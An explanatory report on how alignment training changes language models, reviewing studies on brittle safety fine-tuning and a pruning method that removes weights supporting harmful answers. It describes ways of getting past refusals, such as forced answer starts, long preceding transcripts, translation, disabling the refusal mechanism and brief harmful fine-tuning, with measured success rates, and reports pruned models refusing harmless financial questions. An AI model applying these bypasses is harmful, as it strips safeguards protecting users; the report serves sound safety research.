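# Whether alignment training compresses harmful-generation circuits, and what this says about brittle safety fine-tuning

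## Alignment training and the brittleness of its safeguards

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it on a huge body of writing, which gives it its knowledge and fluency. A shorter phase, alignment training, then teaches it to answer helpfully and to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware. But people can easily get aligned models to comply by phrasing a request oddly, altering the model slightly, or training it a little further. This raises the question of what alignment training changes inside a model.

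In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) claim that an aligned model's harmful answers depend on a very small set of its weights. They also claim that harms as different as malware and hate speech share some of these weights, and that deleting the set severely weakens the model's ability to produce harmful answers but has little effect on its other abilities. They argue that alignment training concentrates harmful generation in so few weights, which they call mechanistic compression, even though refusal remains easy to undo.

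### From base model to aligned model

A model's internal numbers are called weights, or parameters, and are arranged in large matrices. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the model converts the text so far into numbers and passes them through these matrices, layer by layer. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights, which store everything it has learned. Training shows the model some text and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted that text.

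The Allen Institute for AI publishes the details of its training, which most companies keep private. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one model family from start to finish, including the data and the intermediate versions. The 7B version makes a good worked example because Orgad and colleagues use it to follow the internal change stage by stage. Pretraining and two smaller follow-up stages used roughly six trillion tokens and produced a base model, which predicts text well but has not yet had alignment training. The developers deliberately mixed some instruction data into the follow-up stages, so the base model is less distinct from an aligned one than its name suggests.

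*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls everything after that post-training. In Olmo 3, as in many current models, post-training has three stages, and each rewards something different.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rewards imitation. The developers collect prompts with example answers, and the loss on each pair is

L = −log p(answer | prompt),

which is small when the model gives the example answer a high probability. Refusals enter here simply as more examples to copy. For the Olmo 3 version that answers directly, without writing out its reasoning first, the SFT data hold about 2.15 million prompts. Some 110,000 of them, or 5 percent, come from collections about safety.

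Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected answer, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Its main convenience, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes, is that it learns directly from these pairs, without the separate reward model that older methods needed. About a tenth of Olmo 3's 260,000 DPO prompts concern safety. Orgad and colleagues describe this stage as training a model to prefer aligned over misaligned answers, which fits Olmo 3 only loosely. Many of Olmo 3's pairs set an answer from a large model against one from a very small model, so they mostly reward competence, and Ettinger and colleagues say they use the stage to raise capability.

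In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer grades them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Olmo 3's scorers compare mathematical answers with a reference, run code against tests, check whether a response meets its formatting constraints, and use another language model to rate general chat. None of Olmo 3's RL prompts falls in a safety category. Meta's older Llama 2 chat models, by contrast, went through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly on safety data. In that method, a reward model trained on people's preferences does the scoring. Models described as "aligned with RL" may therefore differ in whether their RL included safety training.

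The 7B direct-answer model scored 89.5 out of 100 on Ettinger and colleagues' own safety tests after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after RL. Nearly all of its outward caution was therefore in place after SFT. If the later stages change how the model handles harmful requests, scores like these will not show it.

### Three ways a safeguard gives way

Brittleness is the ease with which a safeguard comes undone. It takes three forms, according to what someone has to touch.

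Unusual inputs can get past a model's safeguards without changing its weights. A model that would decline a plain harmful request can answer it when the request is disguised, translated, or buried in other text. Orgad and colleagues measured several of these conditions with the StrongREJECT score, an automatic rating from 0 to 1 of how compliant and useful an answer to a harmful request is. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, averaged 0.08 on plain requests and above 0.4 when a very long transcript came before the request. Translation alone had a much smaller effect. Requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese averaged about 0.11, compared with 0.03 for the same requests in English.

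Small weight edits require access to the model itself. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that refusal relies on but ordinary tasks do not. These made up about 3 percent of the weights in Llama 2 chat models. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90 percent, while average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tests barely changed. The measure counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so some of those answers may have been useless. The 2026 study differs in that it looks for weights that support complying with harmful requests.

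The best-known result on brittle safeguards comes from further fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues briefly fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful requests across eleven categories that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

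| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Ten examples undid work that had taken the developers thousands of examples or more. The lower half of the table also worried people, because a company that tunes a model to be a better assistant could weaken its refusals without intending any harm or noticing the change.

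Both of those models are now old, and the two findings have not held up equally well. The finding about harmful examples still holds, at least for open models of moderate size. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on six aligned models from four families. The models refused between 91 and 100 percent of harmful requests before the extra training, and between 0 and 6 percent after training on a hundred harmful examples. A separate safety classifier judged most of the new answers unsafe.

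Whether fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety now seems to depend on how the training is done. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that much of the damage comes from poor training settings. On Llama models, better settings cut unsafe answers from 16 percent to about 5 percent with no loss of usefulness, although the count relied on keyword matching, a crude test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science quizzes, reasoning that real users train until the task score is good. Safety usually dipped early in training and then recovered. By the end, both 8B models were about as safe as they had been at the start, one 4B model was safer, and only the 1B model was less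 safe on average.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement error that may have inflated other results. Models tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these replies unsafe.

Still, fine-tuning on benign data can weaken safeguards in newer models. Orgad and colleagues trained three of them on Dolly and saw harmful compliance rise in all three. Llama-3.1-8B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.30, and two larger models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family reached 0.20 and 0.22. Before this training, the models had scored below 0.1 on plain English requests. Dolly is open-ended instruction data with no natural score to train towards, which may partly explain why these results look worse than those on checkable tasks. None of the three newer studies ran these tests on the strongest closed models.

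### A gate, or a gate and something more

Qi and colleagues took their result as a sign that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". That reading has grown into what one can call the gate hypothesis, which is that alignment training adds a refusal gate and leaves everything behind it unchanged from pretraining. The gate is the part of the model that determines whether it declines a request. This would explain why the safeguards are brittle, since anyone who gets past the gate can still use the old abilities.

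There is decent evidence for this. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, a study built on synthetic data, found that three common methods, including DPO, barely change the weights of a model's multi-layer perceptrons (one of the two main kinds of component in each layer). Lee and colleagues found that after harmful fine-tuning had eliminated refusal, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It could do nearly as well on base models that had never had alignment training. So the ability to recognise harm seems to come mostly from pretraining and to survive the loss of refusal.

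Neither finding rules out a deeper change, though. A small shift in the weights can alter which weights a behaviour relies on, and recognising a harmful request is a separate task from writing the answer.

The rival hypothesis accepts the gate but holds that alignment training also reorganises how the model produces harmful text, so that this ability comes to depend on a small group of weights that other abilities hardly use. Once the gate is off, the model may write the same malware as before, but using a different set of weights. The reorganisation therefore can't be detected from the model's outputs alone, and testing for it requires removing weights and checking which abilities are lost.

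Orgad and colleagues do this by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They estimate which weights help produce harmful answers and delete those that aren't also needed for ordinary text. This report calls the deleted weights harmful-response weights for convenience, though the researchers don't identify any part of the base or aligned model as the single source of harm. The experiment becomes informative when they also test the model with the gate already off, because the two hypotheses then lead to different predictions.

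| Condition | Gate only | Gate and reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gate off, all weights in place | Harmful answers return | Harmful answers return |
| Gate on, harmful-response weights removed | Harmful answers fall, because the model refuses more | Harmful answers fall, through more refusal, damaged writing or both |
| Gate off, harmful-response weights removed | Harmful answers persist, or fall only as fast as ordinary abilities do | Harmful answers fall and ordinary abilities mostly survive |
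| The same removal in the base model | About the same trade-off as in the aligned model | A worse trade-off than in the aligned model |

Switching off the gate alone cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, since both predict that the harmful answers will return. Removing weights with the gate still on is nearly as ambiguous, because pruning might only make the model more likely to refuse. The comparison also needs the base model, because pretraining alone could have concentrated harmful generation in a small set of weights. Even a clear difference between base and aligned models might not be due to alignment training, because the aligned model has also had more training of every other kind. Orgad and colleagues concede that only a controlled training experiment could fully separate the two causes.

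### Why "circuit" is a loose word here

People often describe the claim as one about circuits for harmful text, but "circuit" has a stricter meaning in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges carry the output of one component to the next. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, are one kind of component. A circuit for a behaviour is a subgraph that still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is disabled.

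The harmful-response weights fail that test. Orgad and colleagues report that the model collapses when only those weights are kept and all others are set to zero. Writing a harmful answer takes grammar, factual knowledge and the ability to follow a request, all of which depend on weights that the pruning deliberately spares. Orgad and colleagues' experiments therefore establish "necessity but not sufficiency".

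Removing the weights greatly reduces harmful answers but does not always eliminate them. A little further training on harmful examples then restores most of the lost ability, so a model that someone can retrain largely does not need those weights.

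## Finding and removing the weights that produce harmful responses

Orgad and colleagues call their method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP). They compare it to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged.

### How B-TAP chooses weights

The method needs examples of harmful answers, but an aligned model mostly refuses to give them. So the researchers switch off the refusal gate in a copy of the model and record the copy's answers to requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They use 412 requests to score the weights and set aside another 100 to choose settings. They repeat this for each of their three main models, the aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, so that each model's weights are scored on answers it can write itself.

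The scoring uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, L = −log p(answer | request). Since the answer here is harmful, a low loss means that the model readily writes it. The importance score of a weight W is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

where ∂L/∂W, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases slightly.

The formula follows from the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point with a straight line. Changing a weight by a small amount δ changes the loss by about δ times the gradient:

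L(W + δ) ≈ L(W) + δ × ∂L/∂W.

Setting the weight to zero means choosing δ = −W, which gives

L(0) − L(W) ≈ −W × ∂L/∂W = −I(W).

If I(W) is negative, the weight helps produce the harmful answer, so deleting it should raise the loss on that answer and make it less probable. B-TAP keeps weights with positive scores because they make the harmful answer less probable. The score is adapted from SNIP, a method for shrinking networks that Wei and colleagues applied to refusal in their 2024 study.

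The approximation makes the search practical. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all the weights at once, whereas deleting each of the eight billion weights separately would mean rerunning the model after every deletion. But the linear approximation may be inaccurate over the full distance from W to zero, and the score treats each weight as if all the others stayed in place. If two weights have the same function, each can score low because removing it alone changes little. The scores are therefore used only to pick candidate weights, and the real evidence comes from testing the pruned model.

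B-TAP averages each weight's scores over all the harmful answers and keeps their signs. A weight that helps with some answers and hinders others scores near zero, so the top-ranked weights tend to be ones that help with many answers. The scores worked much better on plain text than on text with the formatting markers that chat models normally use. The researchers suspect that the markers skew the scores toward weights that handle the format of a conversation.

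Many of the top-ranked weights could also be essential for writing any text. To protect those, the researchers compute a second set of scores on 412 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. They use the absolute value of these scores because they want to keep any weight that strongly affects benign text in either direction.

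They then choose two fractions. The top q of weights by harmful score are the candidates for pruning, and the top p by benign score are protected. B-TAP prunes the set difference,

S(p, q) = (top q on harmful answers) − (top p on benign answers),

which contains every candidate that isn't also protected.

In a toy model with five invented weights, q and p are both 40 percent, or two weights out of five.

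| Weight | Value W | Gradient on harmful answers | Harmful score I(W) | Size of benign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.24 | 0.05 |
| E | −0.6 | −0.05 | +0.03 | 0.50 |

Weights A and B have the two most negative harmful scores, so they are the candidates for removal. E and B have the two largest benign scores, so they are protected. That leaves only A, which B-TAP sets to zero. B contributes nearly as much to harmful answers as A does, but B-TAP keeps it because ordinary text depends on it too. Ranking by size alone would have put D above C, even though D makes harmful answers less likely.

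Based on these scores, removing A should raise the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.40, which multiplies the answer's probability by e^(−0.40), or roughly 0.67. It should change the loss on benign text by only about 0.02. In a real model each weight's effect is far smaller, and B-TAP removes many thousands of weights together.

The researchers choose p and q by testing many combinations on the 100 requests they held back. They keep the combinations that bring the model's harmfulness score below 0.1 and pick the one with the best accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. If no combination scores below 0.1, they pick the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that keep at least 95 percent of the original accuracy.

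### How many weights B-TAP removes

Orgad and colleagues report pruning about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model's weights, or between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000, which is still a large number of weights. The fraction q is larger than the fraction pruned because it counts the candidates before the subtraction.

| Model | 0.0005% of weights | 0.001% of weights | Candidates before subtraction (q) | Protected weights (p) |
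|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 40,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 (0.004%) | 5.6 million (0.07%) |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 70,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 (0.001%) | 1.4 million (0.01%) |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 160,000 | 320,000 | 224,000 (0.0007%) | 2.2 million (0.007%) |

The counts are based on the models' nominal sizes. Orgad has released pruned versions of all three models, and the download page lists the Qwen models at 15 and 33 billion weights, which would make their counts slightly higher.

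If the reported range holds for Llama, the subtraction removed at least three quarters of the 320,000 candidate weights. Most of the weights that matter most for Llama's harmful answers would then also be among those that matter most for its ordinary ones. Harmful generation in Llama would therefore not be fully separate from ordinary generation. The result still holds, because the claim is only that a separable part exists and that removing it is enough to impair harmful generation.

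### What happens to harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues chose the weights without using any of the requests in the main tests. The test requests come from HEx-PHI, the collection Qi and colleagues used in their fine-tuning study, and cover five of its eleven categories: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech.

The StrongREJECT classifier gives scores near 0 to both refusals and answers that agree to help but contain nothing specific. It can still score an answer too high if the answer merely looks right. In one example, an unpruned and a pruned model had both been through further harmful training. The unpruned model wrote a full technical specification for a tool that fakes business reviews and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description of the tool, and scored 0.81.

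Orgad and colleagues test the models under eight conditions that get past refusal without teaching the model anything new about harmful answers. In the forced-start test, they begin the model's answer as if it were already complying. In the refusal-disabled test, they turn off the model's refusal mechanism and often add a forced start. The remaining conditions change the input in other ways.

Pruning nearly eliminated harmful answers on AdvBench requests with a forced start. The table shows that result and three measures of general ability from the same experiment. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

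| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score, forced start | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.65 |
| Average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tests | 0.63 → 0.58 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Perplexity | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

Results were much more mixed on the harder test, which combines a disabled gate with a forced start on the HEx-PHI requests. Pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 at 14 billion weights and 0.46 at 32 billion. With the gate off, no forced start and no harmful-response weights removed, they scored 0.67 and 0.66. Against that rough baseline, pruning cut the smaller model's score by about four fifths and the larger one's by less than a third.

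Under the same double condition, pruning was more effective on AdvBench, where it could cut the scores of all three models by more than 80 percent while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points. Some of the gap between the two benchmarks probably arises because AdvBench supplied both the harmful answers used to choose the weights and the requests used to tune p and q. The HEx-PHI figures are the better guide to how far the effect carries over to new requests, and they indicate a substantial reduction in two of the models and a modest one in the third. Orgad and colleagues warn against interpreting the differences between models as differences in how separable harmful generation is, because they searched for settings that would demonstrate an effect and didn't try to find the strongest one.

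Another weak result came when 256 example dialogues preceded the request. Pruning reduced the score by only 43.8 percent on Llama, compared with more than 92 percent on both Qwen models. So many examples may act a little like further training, which is known to restore a pruned model's harmful answers, but that wouldn't explain why pruning still worked so well on the Qwen models. Scores on translated requests were already low before pruning, which lowered them further in every model and language.

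The pruned models fail in different ways depending on the test. When only the start of the response is forced, they tend to break off and refuse. When the gate is also off, they often produce incoherent text.

### What else the models lose

The researchers tested the pruned models on benchmarks covering reasoning, factual knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Most scores changed little, and instruction following dropped the most. In the models' answers, the researchers found that pruning had made them more cautious and that they refused too often. They infer that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal.

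Standard benchmarks contain few questions close to sensitive topics, so they are likely to miss this kind of damage. Orgad and colleagues therefore generated harmless requests for financial advice, a subject where models learn to decline some requests, such as those about insider trading. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless requests from 2.3 to 70.1 percent, and the share that got a long answer fell from 86.4 to 12.1 percent. The Qwen models still answered nearly everything, but the share of their answers containing an apology rose from zero to 73.0 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model and 45.9 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model.

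This is a serious loss of usefulness for Llama, and it qualifies the claim that pruning largely spares benign abilities. The model keeps its knowledge and most of its reasoning, but it becomes a poor assistant on at least one legitimate subject. Orgad and colleagues argue that their account predicts this spillover. If the weights are tied to topics the model has learned to refuse, pruning them should also affect harmless requests on neighbouring topics.

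### Three controls

Removing tens of thousands of weights from anywhere in a model might disrupt delicate behaviour. To check, the researchers pruned random sets that matched the real one in the number of weights and the spread of their magnitudes in each part of the model. They matched magnitudes because B-TAP multiplies each gradient by the weight itself and so tends to select large weights, whose removal could do more damage in general. Over three draws, random pruning had almost no effect on harmful answers or on general abilities. This is expected, since most individual weights in a large model matter little, but it rules out the number and size of the deleted weights as the explanation.

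A more demanding control tests whether the top-ranked weights matter more than those just below them. The researchers kept the top q weights and pruned the next q instead. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less. With only a forced start, pruning the two sets had similar effects. When the gate was off as well, models without the next-ranked weights kept more of their harmful ability. The difference was small in Llama and large in both Qwen models. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights also harmed instruction following more than removing the top q did.

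The ranking is informative, but importance seems to decline gradually along it. The harmful-response weights are those above a cutoff that the researchers chose, so it would be a mistake to treat 0.0005 or 0.001 percent as the size of a natural unit inside the model.

The remaining control tests whether B-TAP can isolate any ability, in which case its success with harmful answers would reveal little about them. The researchers collected the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions and used the same procedure to find and remove the weights for factual recall. They could not isolate factual recall. As they pruned more weights, factual accuracy and harmful generation fell together in a roughly straight line in all three models.

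This shows that the method doesn't make everything look separable. But we would expect factual recall to be hard to remove cleanly anyway, because almost every task draws on it, including writing a harmful answer. A narrow benign skill, such as writing recipes or legal letters, would be a closer comparison. If B-TAP could remove one of those just as cleanly, harmful generation would look much less unusual. Orgad and colleagues say that other abilities may also turn out to be separable.

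### Do different harms share weights?

The AdvBench answers mix many kinds of harm, so B-TAP could have found either one group of weights shared by all of them or a separate group for each. The researchers tested this by finding weights from one type of harm and checking whether removing them affected another.

Some requests belong to more than one category. A request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy, so including it could add weights tied to privacy violations to those selected for malware. The researchers had another language model label every AdvBench request with all the categories that applied. For each pair of categories, they kept only requests in the first and outside the second, then checked the selection by hand. They skipped pairs with fewer than 50 requests left, because pruning based on so few examples often damaged the model. The tests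 used HEx-PHI requests from the second category, also checked by hand, with the gate off and a forced start.

Removing the weights for one type of harm also reduced the other type in almost every pairing. For example, the weights that the researchers found using only malware answers also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, subjects that have little in common with malware. Because the gate was off, a general increase in refusal probably does not explain the whole effect.

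The researchers also compared the sets of weights directly, using the Jaccard index. This is the number of weights that two sets share divided by the number in either set:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or about 0.33. Sets as sparse as these would barely overlap by chance. If each held one weight in 100,000, chosen at random, the expected index would be around 0.000005. In all three models, the sets for two harm categories consistently overlapped more than the sets for a harm category and TriviaQA, whose overlap was near zero.

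The pruning results are the stronger of these two pieces of evidence. B-TAP's subtraction step removes weights that matter for ordinary text, which could itself help push the overlap with trivia towards zero. Trivia answers are also usually short, whereas answers to harmful requests tend to be longer and often give instructions, so some of the shared weights might reflect the form of the answers. Alpaca's answers also follow instructions, so protecting the weights it needs should remove much of that influence, but perhaps not all.

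It's also unclear what the shared weights have in common. They may support something about harm itself, or full answers to the kind of request that the model would normally refuse. Both descriptions fit the requests in AdvBench and HEx-PHI, but they differ for harmless financial questions. Pruning made Llama refuse those questions, which tentatively supports the second description. The weights found from one harm overlap only partly with those found from another, and Orgad and colleagues claim no more than shared components.

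### Necessary but not sufficient

That claim is narrower than the researchers' original one. The study had at least three titles during 2026. It is listed for the ICLR conference as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* and for ICML as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The current title drops "unified" and refers to a distinct mechanism shared across harm types. An earlier text described a "coherent, compact, and causally efficacious module" for harmful generation, but in the current one the researchers say they do not claim to have recovered the full mechanism. Both conference abstracts also used compression to explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, and the current abstract no longer does.

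Some settings also changed between versions. For Llama, the share of protected weights rose from 0.001 to 0.07 percent, so the earlier and later figures may come from different pruned models.

The narrower wording fits what pruning can establish. If deleting a set of weights reduces harmful answers, the intact model relied on those weights to write them. This doesn't show that the weights are enough by themselves, and a model stripped down to them collapses, so they aren't.

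Llama kept about half of its harmfulness score in the hardest test, so the deleted weights are necessary for its full score but not for every harmful answer.

A weight can also be necessary for indirect reasons. Deleting it would lower the StrongREJECT score whether it helps compose the harmful text or keeps the model from refusing partway through. The excessive refusals after pruning suggest that some of the weights prevent refusals, while the incoherent answers with the gate off suggest that others help write the text.

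## Comparing aligned models with their base models

All the pruning results so far come from aligned models. To find out what alignment training changed, Orgad and colleagues also pruned several base models and compared each one with its aligned version.

### Why the comparison needs a curve

Pruning both models by the same amount to see which loses more of its harmful ability can mislead. A setting that works well on an aligned model might barely affect its base model, or might wreck it, and neither result would show whether a better setting exists. Single results are also hard to rank. For example, it is unclear whether a model that lost 60 percent of its harmfulness and 4 points of accuracy did better than one that lost 80 percent and 9 points.

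Orgad and colleagues instead try many values of q and p, the two fractions that determine which weights B-TAP removes. At each setting, they measure the model's StrongREJECT score in the forced-start test and its accuracy on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They plot harmfulness on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The unpruned model is towards the upper right, and the pruned versions form a curve from there.

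If harmful answers depend on weights that trivia answers hardly use, the curve first runs left, because harmfulness drops while accuracy holds up. It bends downward only once the pruning reaches weights that both abilities need. If the two abilities depend on the same weights throughout, the curve slopes straight down to the lower left. These invented figures show both cases:

| Pruning | Separable: accuracy | Separable: harmfulness | Entangled: accuracy | Entangled: harmfulness |
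|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Light | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.665 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Heavy | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In the entangled model, every setting reduces accuracy and harmfulness by the same proportion. The factual-recall control in the previous section was close to this pattern.

To reduce each curve to one number, the researchers fix a utility budget b, the most accuracy that pruning may cost. They then report the largest fall in harmfulness that any setting achieves within it:

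R(b) = max [H₀ − H(s)] / H₀, over all settings s with U₀ − U(s) ≤ b.

Here H₀ and U₀ are the harmfulness and accuracy of the unpruned model, and H(s) and U(s) are their values after pruning at setting s. A budget of 0.05 allows medium pruning of the separable model in the table, which removes 90 percent of its harmfulness, but only light pruning of the entangled model, which removes 5 percent.

### Large gaps in Llama and Mistral

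Orgad and colleagues ran this comparison on the 100 AdvBench requests they had kept out of the scoring. When they allowed trivia accuracy to drop by at most five percentage points (a budget of 0.05), harmfulness fell as follows.

| Model | Base: unpruned score | Base: largest fall | Aligned: unpruned score | Aligned: largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.31 (47.5%) | 0.58 | 0.53 (92.2%) |
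| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.10 (18.3%) | 0.70 | 0.46 (65.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.59 | 0.55 (93.5%) | 0.17 | 0.16 (96.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.55 (93.4%) | 0.21 | 0.20 (94.0%) |

The difference is clearest in Llama, where pruning lowers the harmfulness score to about 0.35 in the base model and about 0.05 in the aligned model, although the two had similar scores before pruning. Allowing a larger drop in accuracy hardly helps the base model. Even when a 20-point drop is allowed, the best pruning setting removes only 57.2 percent of its harmfulness.

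The budget is fixed at five points, which slightly favours models that start with lower accuracy. Mistral's base model answers half of the trivia questions correctly, so five points is 10 percent of its accuracy, compared with about 7 percent for the later model. The base models do worse despite this advantage.

Mistral's gap between base and later model is 47 percentage points, slightly larger than Llama's 45. Yet Orgad and colleagues describe Mistral-7B-Instruct as a model that learned to follow instructions without any explicit safety training. If they're right, a gap of this size can appear without safety training, and Llama's gap in the same test can't be attributed to safety training either.

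Part of the explanation may be that Mistral-7B-Instruct picked up some caution anyway. A keyword search found refusals or warnings in 40 percent of its answers before pruning and 83 percent afterwards, so the pruning may mostly have increased that caution. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the aligned models with refusal disabled. In that test, Mistral does much worse than Llama.

### Why the gap nearly vanishes in Qwen

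Pruning reduces the harmfulness score by a larger percentage in the aligned Qwen models than in their base models, but the difference is only 2.8 percentage points for the 14B model and 0.6 for the 32B model. The aligned 14B model starts at 0.17, so 2.8 points is about 0.005 on the StrongREJECT scale, which is too small to interpret. In absolute terms, the base models' scores fall much further, by 0.55 compared with 0.16 for the aligned 14B model and 0.20 for the aligned 32B model. The aligned models' scores are already low before pruning because these models often resist a forced start. The keyword search found a refusal or warning in 87 percent of their answers before pruning.

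By either measure, the Qwen results do not show that alignment training increased separability. Orgad and colleagues' claim that aligned models are substantially more separable "across all model families" is too strong for these figures.

Their explanation is that the Qwen base models were already partly aligned. Both refuse a good share of harmful requests, so the researchers suspect that the pretraining data contained examples of aligned behaviour. If so, the separation could have begun before the official alignment training.

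This explanation implies that base models that refuse more should also be more separable. The study has figures for seven checkpoints from before alignment training, including three from successive stages of Olmo 3's pretraining:

| Base checkpoint | Refusals or warnings, unpruned | After pruning | Fall in harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23% | 13% | 18.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, stage 1 | 33% | 8% | 37.1% |
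| Olmo 3 7B, stage 2 | 45% | 13% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, stage 3 | 50% | 58% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40% | 96% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 79% | 93.5% |

A model's refusal rate before pruning poorly predicts how much pruning reduces its harmfulness. The second Olmo checkpoint refuses about as often as the Qwen models, but its harmfulness falls by only half as much. Llama's harmfulness falls by about as much as that Olmo checkpoint's, although Llama refuses less than half as often.

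The change in refusals fits much better. Pruning made both Qwen base models refuse far more, but it made the first two Olmo checkpoints and Mistral refuse less. Across all their models and budgets, Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.656 between the fall in harmfulness and the rise in refusals. Each model contributes several data points, so there is less independent evidence for this correlation than the number of points suggests.

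A better version of the explanation is therefore that Qwen's base models tend to refuse, and that pruning can strengthen this tendency. But this makes it unclear whether pruning damaged their ability to write harmful text or only made them refuse more. The researchers ran the refusal-disabled test only on aligned models, so they can't tell how much of the fall in the base models' harmful output would remain with refusal disabled.

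Model size could also explain Qwen's results. The two Qwen base models have 14 and 32 billion parameters, while all the others in the table have 7 or 8 billion. If larger models are generally more separable, Qwen's results may have nothing to do with alignment data. Alibaba has also released a 7B base model in the same family, and pruning it would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Was there alignment data in Qwen's pretraining?

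Decent outside evidence suggests that Qwen's base models are unusual. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and checked whether each model answered or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time, even without the formatting that normally marks text as a conversation. Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek models did better with such formatting. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions joined to their answers, which would make the base models resemble models that have already had supervised fine-tuning. However, the Qwen models they tested had only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and none of the questions was harmful.

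The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) documents a way aligned behaviour could have entered the base models. The developers used earlier aligned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge. This text could carry the aligned models' style and perhaps some of their caution. However, those subjects would rarely prompt a refusal, and the report mentions no refusals or safety examples in the pretraining data.

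Refusals alone are weak evidence that a base model was trained on alignment data, because ordinary text can also teach a model to refuse. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models refused an average of 48 percent of 100 harmful requests. Their chat versions refused 90 percent. One of the base models, Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half the time, even though its training text predates ChatGPT and so can't include ChatGPT's refusals. Its refusals were short and blunt, and sometimes claimed not to understand the request. The researchers' best guess is that base models learn to refuse from the many people on the internet who say they can't help.

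Refusal is hard to measure in a base model because the model continues whatever text it receives, so its refusal rate depends heavily on how the prompt sets the scene. According to the comments under the post, Pythia, an older base model, refused 13 percent of the requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant, and all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite.

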